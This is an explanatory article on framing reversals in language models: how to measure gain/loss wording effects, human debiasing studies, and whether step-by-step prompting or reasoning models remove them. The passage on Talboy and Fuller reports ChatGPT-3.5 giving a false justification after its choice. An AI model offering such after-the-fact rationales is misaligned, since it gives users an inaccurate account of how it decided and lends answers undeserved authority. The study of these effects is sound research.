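# Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models as remedies for framing reversals in language models

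## What is a framing reversal, and what would count as removing it?

A framing effect is a change in someone's judgement or choice caused by the wording of a question when the facts stay the same. In the best-known kind, people tend to take a sure option when the wording presents the outcomes as gains, and to gamble when it presents the same outcomes as losses. A chooser who switches this way shows a framing reversal. Psychologists have documented the pattern in people since around 1980, and large language models show it too. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that six models answering without reasoning first chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording.

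A user who wants to remove framing reversals can ask the model to reason step by step, tell it to look at the problem in both wordings, or switch to a model trained to reason before answering. To judge whether any of these works, we need to define a reversal and decide how to count it. Some obvious ways of counting give a high score when the wording has no effect, and others give zero when the effect is large.

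### The disease problem

The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and that officials could choose between two programmes. One group read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

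| | Gain frame (152 people) | Loss frame (155 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | "400 people will die": 22% chose it |
| Gamble | One-in-three chance of saving all 600, two-in-three chance of saving nobody: 28% chose it | One-in-three chance that nobody dies, two-in-three chance that all 600 die: 78% chose it |

Both columns describe the same pair of programmes. If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, and the gamble is all or nothing in either wording. The expected value (the average outcome, weighted by probability) is 200 survivors for every cell of the table. Yet most people choose the sure option under the gain frame and the gamble under the loss frame. The framing gap is the share choosing the sure option under the gain frame minus the share choosing it under the loss frame, which here is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. With groups of this size,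 the margin of error on that gap is about 10 points either way, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Each student in this experiment saw only one version, so nobody reversed a choice, but the results let us estimate how many people would. If the two groups were alike, 72% of people take the sure option under the gain frame and only 22% take it under the loss frame, so between 50% and 72% would switch from the sure option to the gamble. To observe the switch directly, Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) gave 102 participants both frames in sessions a week apart and analyzed the difference between each person's responses. This is easier with language models, because a researcher can give the same model either version repeatedly, each time in a new conversation that holds no trace of the other.

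Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, an account of risky choice they had proposed two years earlier in *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979). It holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional unit counts for less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that subjective value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so people prefer the sure option. When the outcomes are described as deaths, losing 400 people for certain counts as a loss of 20, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 counts as a loss of about 16.3, so people prefer the gamble. The full theory also distorts the probabilities and gives losses extra weight, but this example needs neither. If subjective value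 were proportional to the number of lives, the two options would be equal in both framings.

### Description invariance

The students' answers violate a principle that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, call description invariance, the requirement that "equivalent formulations of a choice problem should give rise to the same preference order". In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) let the chooser decide which formulations are equivalent. If the chooser would, on reflection, regard two descriptions as describing the same problem, they should lead to the same choice, even without that reflection. Decision theorists have given up other axioms of rational choice when the evidence went against them, but according to the 1986 essay they all accept invariance.

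The 1981 article compares framing to viewing mountains from different places. If one peak looks taller than its neighbour from the valley but shorter from the ridge, the hiker knows that one impression is wrong, even without knowing the true heights. The disease problem is harder because it has no correct answer. Its options have equal expected value, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that it is not obvious which of the two preferences a person should give up. A study can therefore score a remedy on this problem only by agreement between the frames, not by the share of correct answers.

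According to the 1986 essay, two procedures would guarantee that agreement. A chooser could translate every version of a problem into one standard form before deciding, for example by always counting survivors, or could rank options by their expected value, which rewording doesn't change. People do neither spontaneously, according to the essay. The hope behind the remedies is roughly that a language model might do one or the other if prompted or trained to. But ranking by expected value doesn't settle the disease problem, because the options tie, and the wording could still determine the choice.

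The disease problem itself has also been criticised because "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, whereas the gamble states both of its possible outcomes. A reader who takes the sentence to mean "at least 200" has reason to prefer that programme to the one in which 400 die, and so may answer the two versions differently without being inconsistent. According to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options carry only positive information, only negative information ("400 people will not be saved") or both. Chandramouli and Gernand raise the same doubt about their own outbreak scenario, where one version mentions only people saved and the other only deaths. A gap on such an item may therefore reflect both a true violation of invariance and a reasonable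 reading of an incomplete sentence.

### Redescription, attribute framing and reflection

Researchers use the word "framing" for several different effects that have little to do with each other. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* that this was partly why the literature looked inconsistent. They separated risky-choice framing from attribute framing, which concerns how people evaluate a thing, and from goal framing, which concerns how persuasive a message is.

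In risky-choice framing, the researcher describes the same choice involving risk in different ways, without changing the outcomes. One option is usually certain, but it doesn't have to be. In a study of lung-cancer treatments described in the 1986 essay, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when they were given survival rates, and 44% did when they were given the equivalent death rates.

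Attribute framing describes one feature of a single thing in positive or negative terms. Someone may rate an operation higher when told that 90 in 100 patients survive it than when told that 10 in 100 do not, even though they are not choosing between risks. Much of the work on language models is closer to attribute framing than to risky choice. Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, reworded 1,000 real sentences in a positive or negative light and recorded the sentiment that people and eleven models found in them. The models' shifts in sentiment resembled the human ones, with correlations of 0.52 or higher. This result concerns tone and does not show that the same models would abandon a sure option for a gamble. Chandramouli and Gernand make a similar point about a 2024 test of GPT-3.5 by Suri and colleagues,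 which people sometimes cite as evidence on risky choice although its task used attribute framing.

Reflection, which turns every gain in a problem into an equal loss, is easier to confuse with a framing reversal. A pair of money problems from the 1986 essay shows the difference. One group imagined being $300 richer and chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing, and 72% took the sure gain. Another group imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing, and only 36% took the sure loss. With the starting money included, both groups faced the same choice between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500, so the 36-point gap violates description invariance.

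Without the sentences about being $300 or $500 richer, one choice is about winning $100 and the other is about losing $100, which are different outcomes. An economist may find it odd for a person to play safe with the gain and gamble with the loss, but the two choices don't contradict each other. In an often-quoted pair of decisions from the 1981 article, 84% of respondents took a sure gain of $240 and 13% took a sure loss of $750. That difference of 71 points is larger than the one in the disease problem, but it isn't a framing gap, because these outcomes also differ.

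A chooser who maximises expected value should often answer reflected problems differently. If option A is better than option B when the amounts are gains, A is worse when the same amounts are losses, so the chooser should switch. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses a consistency score for gains and losses that counts such mirror-image choices as agreement. On the disease problem, the same kind of score would be highest for a full reversal. It is therefore worth checking which of these manipulations each study used before comparing their numbers.

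### Ways of counting

The framing gap is the simplest measure. It is positive when the model follows the usual human pattern and negative when it does the opposite. It requires matched items. Chandramouli and Gernand's four original scenarios described an outbreak and a reserve fund in gain wording and a storm and a wildfire in loss wording, so a difference between the frames could have come from the topics. For the models, they added a mirrored version of each scenario so that every topic appeared in both frames.

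Averaging signed gaps across items can hide framing effects. If a model chooses the sure option 90% of the time under the gain frame and 40% under the loss frame on one item (a gap of +50 points), and 40% and 90% on another (a gap of −50), its average gap is zero, even though the wording shifts its choices by 50 points on both items. Averaging the absolute gaps gives 50, which is a fairer description. The work on mismatched descriptions found negative gaps with some ways of describing the options, and a prompt that warns a model about framing could plausibly produce them too, by making it overcorrect.

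Absolute scores have the opposite fault of showing a gap even when there is no framing effect, because chance differences between the two frames no longer cancel out when averaged across items. If a model chooses the sure option 70% of the time under either wording, the average absolute gap will be about 16 points with ten answers per version and about 9 points with thirty. It is safest to publish the signed gap for each item along with the number of answers behind it.

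Another approach is to ask the model each item once in each frame and report the percentage of matched pairs in which its choices differ. This measure is the most likely to mislead, even though it is close to what the word "reversal" suggests.

### Disagreement that has nothing to do with wording

Language models normally sample their output at random from weighted possibilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The earlier model, which chooses the sure option 70% of the time in both frames, has a framing gap of zero. But if a researcher independently samples one answer from each frame, the probability that one is the sure option and the other is the gamble is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The researcher would therefore record a reversal in 42% of pairs. Two answers to the gain version would also disagree 42% of the time.

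This matters for remedies because reasoning could make a model more decisive without changing its sensitivity to wording. Suppose a new prompt raises this model's rate of choosing one option from 70% to 95% in both frames. Disagreement within pairs falls from 42% to 9.5%, which could be mistaken for the removal of a framing effect even though the model never had one.

The solution is to repeat each version and compare disagreement across frames with disagreement within a frame. If G is the probability of choosing the sure option under the gain frame and L is the same probability under the loss frame, two independent answers, one from each frame, disagree with probability G(1 − L) + L(1 − G). Two independent answers from the same frame disagree with probability 2G(1 − G) for the gain frame or 2L(1 − L) for the loss frame. Subtracting the average of those two from the cross-frame probability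 leaves exactly (G − L)², the square of the framing gap.

In the 1981 data, two students drawn at random from different groups have about a 62% chance of having chosen differently, compared with about 37% for two students from the same group, averaged over the groups. The difference is 25 points, or 0.25, which is the square of the 0.5 framing gap. Because the gap is squared, small gaps barely affect pair counts, and a framing gap of 10 points adds only one point of disagreement. Counting the two directions of disagreement separately recovers the gap itself. In the disease problem, about 56% of cross-group pairs go from the sure option to the gamble and 6% go the other way, and the difference is the original 50 points.

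Setting the model's temperature, the control for randomness in its output, to zero can hide a framing effect or exaggerate it, because the model then nearly always gives its single most likely answer. A model that otherwise chooses the sure option 90% of the time under gains and 55% under losses would answer "sure" both times, and the 35-point gap would vanish from the data. A model that chooses it 52% of the time under gains and 48% under losses would seem to reverse completely.

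### Conversational models, step-by-step prompts and reasoning models

The remedies differ in what they change. Developers make a conversational model by training a language model to predict text, then tuning it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. When given the disease problem and asked for a single letter, the model usually replies without writing out any reasoning first.

Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the prompt. The user asks for intermediate steps before the answer, often just by telling the model to think step by step. The model generates each piece of text based on all the text before it, so these steps can affect its choice. If they note that 200 survivors means 400 deaths, the model has much the same information written out when it chooses in the gain and loss versions. But the model can also write only about the value of saving 200 people for certain, and so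 stay within the original framing.

Developers train a reasoning model further, typically on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics, so that it reasons at length before replying without being asked to. Ge and colleagues class GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as reasoning models, and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash as conversational models. The categories overlap somewhat, since Gemini 2.5 Flash has an optional thinking step that Chandramouli and Gernand had to switch off to make the model answer directly.

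These differences limit what we can conclude from a comparison. When a chain-of-thought prompt shrinks the gap, the cause is something in the new prompt or the text it produced, because the model has not changed. When a reasoning model has a smaller gap than a conversational one, the cause could be the reasoning, but it could also be a difference in size, training data or tuning.

### What a successful remedy has to show

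To remove a framing reversal, a remedy must at least make the model choose the sure option equally often in both frames. A statistically non-significant gap does not establish this, because a small study can miss even a large gap. The confidence interval has to be narrow enough to exclude gaps that would matter. Chandramouli and Gernand set their limit at 10 points. They call a model "swayed" if its gap is at least that large and the interval excludes zero, "within threshold" if the whole interval lies inside ±10 points, and "inconclusive" otherwise. They admit that the 10-point limit is a judgement, but it lets them distinguish models shown to have little or no gap from models with too little data to tell.

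Meeting that standard takes more answers than one might guess. For a model at 70% in both frames, thirty answers per frame leave a margin of roughly 23 points either way, so even an observed gap of exactly zero would be inconclusive. It takes about 160 answers per frame before the interval around zero fits inside the limit. (Models that nearly always choose the same option need fewer.)

However, more answers to the same item won't show that the remedy works on other items. In Chandramouli and Gernand's data, paraphrasing the sentences while keeping every number and the same frame moved the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The test needs many scenarios that differ in topic and wording, and the gap should be small on each one, because positive and negative gaps can cancel in an average.

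The last condition concerns models that show no framing gap but may not have recognised the two descriptions as equivalent. A model that always takes the sure option has no framing gap and no reversals, so it would score perfectly on every measure above. A model that flips a fair coin has no framing gap either. To catch a fixed habit, the researcher can change the numbers while keeping the two wordings. If the sure option drops from 200 survivors to 20 and the gamble stays the same, most choosers should move to the gamble in both frames. If the sure option rises to 500, they should move back. If a model takes the sure option even at 20 survivors, its matching answers to the original problem are weak evidence that it recognised the two descriptions as equivalent.

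## Does thinking harder cure framing effects in people?

Psychologists tried versions of these remedies on people long before researchers tried them on language models. They asked participants to give reasons for their choices, made them wait before answering, had them list pros and cons, and showed them the same problem in both wordings. Some of these experiments removed the framing effect, some left it unchanged, and a few made it larger.

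### Why thinking was supposed to help

Dual-process accounts divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, effortful, analytic kind. In the disease problem, people thinking fast accept the wording as given, so "200 people will be saved" sounds like a gain worth securing and "400 people will die" sounds like a loss worth gambling to avoid. People thinking more slowly could restate either sentence as the other and would then see that both describe the same programme. Lee and Lee (2009), in *The Korean Journal of Cognitive and Biological Psychology*, set out the resulting prediction that the framing effect should shrink or disappear if deeper processing engages the analytic system.

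This argument has a weak point. Almost any adult can subtract 200 from 600, so people who show the effect can translate one wording into the other but don't think to do it. Extra time or effort helps only if they use some of it to do the subtraction, and they could just as well use it to dwell on how good it would be to save 200 people.

Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, doubted that effort would be enough to remove framing effects. They found the effects as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones, and wrote that they "resemble perceptual illusions more than computational errors". People stop making a mistake in a sum once they find it, but they still see one line in a visual illusion as longer after measuring both and finding them equal.

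### Giving reasons

Researchers most often tried to make people think harder by asking them to justify their choice. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) reviewed the early attempts and found the results much less encouraging than their reputation suggested.

Miller and Fagley (1991) gave participants the disease problem and several money gambles, and asked half of them for a rationale. They concluded that the wording mattered only when they did not ask for one. But according to LeBoeuf and Shafir, two of the problems showed a framing effect without a rationale, a different problem showed one only with a rationale, and several others showed none either way. The problems that showed no effect without a rationale provide no evidence on whether asking for one removes framing effects.

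Takemura ran two experiments on justification and got opposite results. In the 1994 experiment, participants who justified their choices showed no framing effect. In the 1993 experiment, 54% of those giving a justification chose the gamble under the gain frame and 81% under the loss frame. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect, because a majority preferred the gamble under both frames. LeBoeuf and Shafir rightly object that the test should be how far the wording shifts people's choices, and here it shifted them by 27 percentage points. Whether the shift crosses the 50% line depends on how attractive the gamble was to begin with.

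Sieck and Yates (1997) also found a smaller effect among people who justified their answers to the disease problem, but only after having them think about it for 50 minutes. Even then, the share choosing the sure option was 18 percentage points higher under the gain frame. By then, participants may have thought the problem through or forgotten its original wording.

Lee and Lee found a clearer benefit. On a life-saving problem, the control group showed a framing effect, but participants who had to base their choice on reasons did not.

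LeBoeuf and Shafir thought the contradictions might arise because studies relied on only one or two problems each, so they ran a larger experiment. They gave 365 Princeton undergraduates up to seven problems, each in only one of its two wordings. Half the students had to explain their choices briefly. All filled in the Need for Cognition scale, an 18-item questionnaire on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers split them at the median into high and low scorers.

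Every problem produced a framing effect. In the disease problem, 28% chose the gamble under the gain frame and 68% under the loss frame. In the 1986 money problem with different starting sums, 28% and 57% did. Neither asking for reasons nor a high score on the scale reliably reduced the effect on any problem. The only significant interaction was in the opposite direction. In a choice between surgery and radiation, the wording clearly affected the students who explained their choices but had no significant effect on the others. With so many interactions tested, about one such result would be expected by chance.

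A moderate benefit from giving reasons could have gone unnoticed on the disease problem alone, because with 234 students divided into four groups, the difference between the two framing gaps has a margin of error of roughly 23 percentage points. A large and general benefit would be unlikely to go unnoticed on all seven problems. The evidence on Need for Cognition is more precise. LeBoeuf and Shafir calculated how often each student's answers followed the direction of the wording. This rate averaged 63%, where 50% would mean no influence, and its correlation with the Need for Cognition score was 0.02.

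However, the instruction asked students which option they preferred and then told them to "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice", so a student could pick an option on impulse and then defend it. Writing down reasons after a choice can't influence it, though some students may have thought ahead because they knew they would have to explain themselves. LeBoeuf and Shafir describe their instruction as virtually identical to those in earlier studies, so the same problem affects much of this literature.

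### Taking longer

Giving people more time avoids that difficulty, because the thinking has to come before the answer. *Effect of Decision Time on Framing of Decision* (Takemura) tested 114 men and women. Those who thought relatively briefly showed the usual framing effect, while those who had enough time mostly chose consistently. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*. The dual-process account predicts both results.

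Igou and Bless (2004), in *More thought*, found the reverse in three studies with scenarios similar to the disease problem. In two of them, the framing effect was largest among participants who spent more time on the decision, and in the other it was largest among those with more motivation to think. Their later article *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (2007), which appears to report the same studies, specifies that the extra motivation came from participants expecting to answer for their decision. This closely resembles being asked for reasons, which other researchers used to reduce framing effects.

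Igou and Bless also found that more thought enlarged the framing effect only when the context required participants to add information to make sense of the scenario. They call this kind of thinking substantive processing, in which a person constructs part of the problem while trying to solve it.

In the gain version of the disease problem, the sure option never mentions the other 400 people, which leaves readers to infer what happens to them. Someone who thinks hard about "200 people will be saved" might imagine the survivors in detail or wonder whether others could also recover, while "400 people will die" prompts different thoughts. If readers fill the gaps with whatever the wording suggests, more thought would make the two groups' choices differ more. This is a plausible explanation for why extra thought helped or hurt depending on the scenario, but that finding alone doesn't show what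 participants were imagining.

So the two sets of experiments on time may not contradict each other. Someone with an extra minute could spend it working out the missing number or elaborating on the given one, and would do the same amount of thinking either way.

### Listing advantages and disadvantages

Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, tested a more structured task with 102 undergraduates, who read three vignettes about medical treatments. One group listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing, and a control group did not. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the vignettes, and the group that made lists showed it in neither.

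This could have a different effect from asking for reasons, because a person justifying a choice needs to find only what is good about the chosen option. Someone listing the disadvantages of an operation with a 90% survival rate will probably notice that 10% of patients die, which is the other frame. Listing disadvantages therefore makes it natural to reword the problem, even without an instruction to do so.

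However, the evidence is thin. If Almashat and colleagues divided the students evenly, only about 25 people read each wording in each condition, so the measured framing gap has a margin of error of up to 28 percentage points. Lists look promising, but the experiment does not establish that they bring the gap close to zero.

### Seeing both versions

Showing people both wordings is the most direct way to help them notice that the two are equivalent. According to Kahneman and Tversky, this doesn't eliminate the framing effect, even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Respondents confronted with their conflicting answers are typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still want to play safe in the version about lives saved and gamble in the version about lives lost, but they also want to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky give no figures for this, so we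 can't tell how many people still had these conflicting wishes after rereading.

In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) had 31 students rate their preferences in 18 problems, made up of nine matched pairs whose members never appeared back to back. She then showed them each pair together and asked whether they should treat the two situations the same way. On the disease problem, 65% had treated the versions differently, but only 10% thought they should. The students didn't say this about every pair, though. In one about playing tennis with a painful elbow, most gave a higher estimate of how often they would play if they had paid for a club membership, and most also defended the difference.

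The 65% figure may include students who did not change sides, because Frisch had them answer on a scale from 1 (definitely the sure option) to 10 (definitely the gamble). The average answer moved from 4.4 under the gain frame to 6.4 under the loss frame. When LeBoeuf and Shafir asked students in a second experiment to choose one of the two options, only 28% gave inconsistent answers to the disease problem, a proportion they describe as similar to those in Frisch's later study of 1993 and in Stanovich and West (1998).

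That second experiment is the most informative human study for judging remedies. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 undergraduates both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between and different names for the programmes. Among high scorers on Need for Cognition, 79% were consistent, compared with 65% of low scorers. Taken alone, this looks like good evidence that thoughtful people resist framing.

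But the researchers also looked at the first answers on their own. Among students who saw the gain frame first, 25% chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who saw the loss frame first. High and low scorers showed this 32-point gap equally. When they saw the second version, though, high scorers were more likely to recognise the problem and stay with their earlier choice.

The published percentages also let us estimate the framing gap in the second answers. Three-quarters of the inconsistent students switched in the usual direction, about 21% of the whole sample, and 7% switched the other way, so the gap across both answers combined was about 14 points. The gap in the first answers was 32 points. If equal numbers of students saw each version first, the gap in the second answers must have been about −4 points, close to zero. Many of the students were repeating a choice that the first wording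 had influenced, so a researcher looking only at the second answers would wrongly conclude that the wording made no difference.

Stanovich and West's study has this ambiguity too. They found that people who answered both versions consistently had higher cognitive ability, and took this as evidence that ability helps people follow the norms of rational choice. But LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that Stanovich and West did not report whether people with higher ability were less affected by the first frame they saw. The advantage also seems to depend on remembering the first version, since Need for Cognition no longer predicted who would be consistent when Levin, Gaeth and colleagues separated the versions by a week.

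### Thinking longer and translating

These results fit a distinction between thinking longer within a frame and translating between frames. Someone who thinks longer within the gain frame collects more reasons for saving 200 people, while someone who translates also works out that 400 will die and takes that into account. LeBoeuf and Shafir argue that people rarely translate on their own. Listeners easily turn different sentences into a common meaning, but decision-makers usually leave options as they were described. People who see only one version of a problem also have no reason to look for an inconsistency, because they have given only one answer.

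On this view, asking people for reasons is unreliable because they can draw a good reason entirely from the given wording. Asking them to list pros and cons works better because it prompts them to look for the other side. LeBoeuf and Shafir also mention two studies in which the researchers supplied the missing information. McNeil and colleagues (1988) had some success with scenarios that combined both frames, as did Jou and colleagues (1996) with longer scenarios that causally linked the gains and the losses.

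The main weakness of this explanation is that it was fitted to the results afterwards. None of these experiments compared a group told to think longer with a group told to write out the opposite wording, with everything else held equal. Takemura's participants apparently became consistent just by having more time. Some may have done the subtraction unprompted, but the result doesn't show whether they did.

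Translation may not be enough either. The people Kahneman and Tversky described had both versions in front of them, understood that they were equivalent and still felt drawn to opposite choices. LeBoeuf and Shafir compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that a viewer can see from two angles but never from both at once. People who know that 200 survivors means 400 deaths can see that their two answers should match, but they still need some way to decide which answer to give. In the second Princeton experiment, many seem to have settled on whatever they chose first.

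### What this predicts for language models

If models resemble people in this respect, chain-of-thought prompting should reduce framing effects more when the model works out the complementary number before choosing than when it only elaborates on the number given. Researchers can check this by sorting responses according to which kind of reasoning they contain and comparing the size of the framing effect in the two groups. Extra reasoning is most likely to backfire on items that leave part of the outcome unstated. If a prompt lets the model answer first and explain afterwards, the explanation should not affect that answer.

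Instructions to consider both frames should work better, because they directly ask the model to translate one frame into the other. But the Princeton results suggest that the model might recognise that the two wordings are equivalent and then follow whichever came first. Researchers therefore need to test the two versions in separate conversations, since matching answers within one conversation may only mean that the model repeated itself.

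Neutral restatement has the strongest predicted effect. If a procedure turns both versions into identical text and the model chooses from that text alone, the original wording cannot affect the choice. But the neutral text is hard to choose. Kahneman and Tversky asked whether people should judge a health programme by overall mortality, by mortality from disease or by deaths from the one disease in question, and saw no obvious answer. A standard form that counts survivors could also make a model choose the safe option every time, while one that counts deaths could make it choose the gamble every time. Either would remove the reversal, but the model's choice would still depend on the wording of the standard form.

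Reasoning models may routinely work out unstated quantities because of their training on mathematics. If so, they should translate one framing into the other without being asked, and show a smaller gap between framings even when they see only one version. Or they may be like the students who scored high on Need for Cognition, who were consistent when they could see both versions but as easily swayed as anyone when they saw one. Giving a model longer to think should help only in the first case, and could widen the gap in the second.

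## Does asking a model to reason step by step remove the reversals?

Language models are less likely to be misled by the wording of arithmetic problems and logic puzzles when they write out their steps. Very few published studies test whether this also holds for choices between a sure option and a gamble, by having the same model answer the same gain and loss problems with and without steps. The puzzle results show which kinds of steps help, but they may not carry over to the disease problem, which has no correct answer for the steps to reach.

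### How written steps can change a choice

Written steps can change a model's choice because the model generates the rest of its reply from text that now includes them. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compares this to a person working on a notepad.

Step-by-step reasoning can only help if the steps come before the answer, so a brief explanation requested after the answer may have no effect on it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for a recommendation, some scores and then a short explanation, and the recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Some of those models may have reasoned before answering, but for the others the explanation came too late to affect the recommendation.

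When the steps do come first, the wording can still influence the choice in two ways. The probability of choosing the sure option is a weighted average over all the reasoning the model might write:

P(sure | frame) = Σ P(steps | frame) × P(sure | frame, steps)

When a model reasons step by step, its chance of choosing the sure option under a given frame depends on how likely it is to write particular steps under that frame, and how likely it is to choose the sure option after writing them, with the original wording still in the prompt. The reasoning closes the framing gap only if it leads to the same mix of choices in both frames.

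Suppose a model answering directly takes the sure option 90% of the time when the outcomes are framed as gains and 40% when they are framed as losses, a gap of 50 points. With a step-by-step prompt, half its replies work out both the survivors and the deaths, and these take the sure option 70% of the time in either frame. The other half only elaborate on the given wording and still take the sure option 90% of the time under gains and 40% under losses. The overall gap falls to 25 points, all of which comes from this second half.

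Hagendorff and colleagues found that reasoning step by step helped an older model, GPT-3-davinci-003. They wrote 150 puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. One asks when a cave is half full of bats if their number doubles every day and they fill it on day 60. The answer is day 59, but day 30 comes to mind first. The model gave the tempting answer to 80% of the puzzles and the correct one to 5%. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", tempting answers fell to 29% and correct ones rose to 28%.

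The remaining 43% were wrong in some other way, up from 15%. This matters for framing because a prompt that only made a model's choices more random would also shrink its framing gap.

The newer ChatGPT-4 wrote steps for most of the puzzles without being told to. When the researchers told it to give the shortest possible answer, its accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%. But later models can still need steps for framing problems. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Chandramouli and Gernand tested in November 2026, both showed large gaps when answering with a single letter.

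### The disease problem ends in a tie

The most obvious reasoning step in the disease problem is to calculate expected values, but both programmes have an expected outcome of 200 survivors and 400 deaths. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, is indifferent between them. A model that has finished the calculation therefore still has to choose a programme on some other basis.

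In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave GPT-4 both versions of the disease problem in August 2023. It reversed its choice even though it calculated each time that the two programmes had the same expected outcome. In the gain version, it calculated that each programme would save 200 people on average, then chose the sure option because the gamble carried a two-thirds risk of saving nobody. In the loss version, it calculated 400 expected deaths for each programme, then chose the gamble because it "offers a chance that nobody dies".

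GPT-4's arithmetic was correct both times, but it counted only survivors in the gain version and only deaths in the loss version, so it never translated one into the other. Its reasons for breaking the tie also followed the wording. It emphasised the gamble's bad outcome when the prompt was about saving people and its good outcome when the prompt was about deaths, though each reason would have applied equally well to the other version.

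Talboy and Fuller printed one reply per frame, so we can't tell how often GPT-4 would have answered this way. A model that chose at random would produce the same pair of answers a quarter of the time. They also told the models to imagine being human, which may have encouraged human-like answers. They did not ask the models to reason step by step. GPT-4's replies do show that a model can calculate the expected values correctly in both frames and still give opposite answers.

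ChatGPT-3.5 provides a clearer example of a reason that only defends a choice. In March 2023, it answered the loss version by first naming the gamble, then gave the reason that 400 certain deaths were worse than the gamble's worst case, which it correctly listed as 600 deaths. That reason is false, and it came after the choice, so it could not have affected it. Talboy and Fuller worry that such explanations give answers undeserved authority, since readers may take them as evidence that the model thought the problem through.

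Google's Bard also reversed in March, but in August it chose the sure option in both versions. It calculated expected values only in the gain version. Its reply to the loss version gave just a preference for a known outcome and against risking 600 deaths. So this consistency, which again rests on one reply per frame, didn't come from calculating expected values in both frames.

Step-by-step reasoning would remove the reversal if it led the model to break the tie by the same rule every time. That rule could be "take the certain option when the averages are equal" or "take any chance of saving everyone". Arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either rule, and a general request to think step by step doesn't supply a rule.

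Longer reasoning can also leave the frame's assumptions in place. *FramingQA* (2026) studies a different kind of framing, in which the question suggests an answer, and attributes models' inconsistent replies to reasoning from that suggestion. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports signs that models' written steps favour the answer they were already inclined to give. It gives this as one reason why steps help more with mathematics than with commonsense questions, which have fewer formal rules. The disease problem involves some mathematics, but the model must still choose an option after doing it.

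### Direct comparisons are scarce

A direct test of step-by-step reasoning would give one model matched gain and loss problems, once with a direct-answer prompt and once with a step-by-step prompt, and compare the two framing gaps. Ge and colleagues come closest in their study of 20 models, which includes prompts for a short or a mathematical explanation, but their main comparison is between types of model. Several other studies tested only direct answers. For example, the attribute-framing test of GPT-3.5 in Suri and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) asked for a doctor's rating of a medicine "in one sentence, without justification".

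Chandramouli and Gernand provide a good direct-answer baseline, but no step-by-step results to set against it. These are the shares choosing the sure option in the condition where the models saw only the scenario, with 120 answers per frame from each model:

| Model | Gain frame | Loss frame | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
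| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded figures, so one differs by a point from the percentages shown.)

All six models usually chose the sure option when outcomes were framed as gains, so a prompt could close most of the gap between frames simply by making them choose it under the loss frame too. A study of step-by-step prompting should therefore report the choice rates for both frames, along with the written steps.

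The missing experiment would be cheap, because another 120 step-by-step answers per frame would be enough to detect a large improvement in GPT-4.1. If its gap halved to 31 points, the margin of error on that reduction would be about ±12 points. Money would be better spent on more scenarios than on more answers, because Chandramouli and Gernand used only four topics.

The experiment would need several versions of both prompts. A step-by-step instruction adds words and changes the format of the reply, and even paraphrases that kept the frame substantially changed some models' gaps. With only one version of each prompt, a researcher could mistake these incidental effects for a benefit of reasoning. It would also help to include a prompt that makes the model write something irrelevant to the calculation before it answers.

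### Steps and wording in arithmetic problems

The largest related comparison uses MathComp, a benchmark that Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) built from 300 pairs of arithmetic problems for *More or Less Wrong*. In one problem, a person cleans for 8 hours on Monday, half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday, 28 hours in all. The model must say whether a second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first person's.

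Each scenario has 14 prompts. Two are neutral, and the other 12 contain "more", "less" or "equal" in either a question ("Did Person A spend more...") or a suggestive remark ("Person A often spends more..."), placed at the beginning or the end. Shafiei and colleagues ran every prompt on six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the GPT, Claude and Qwen families.

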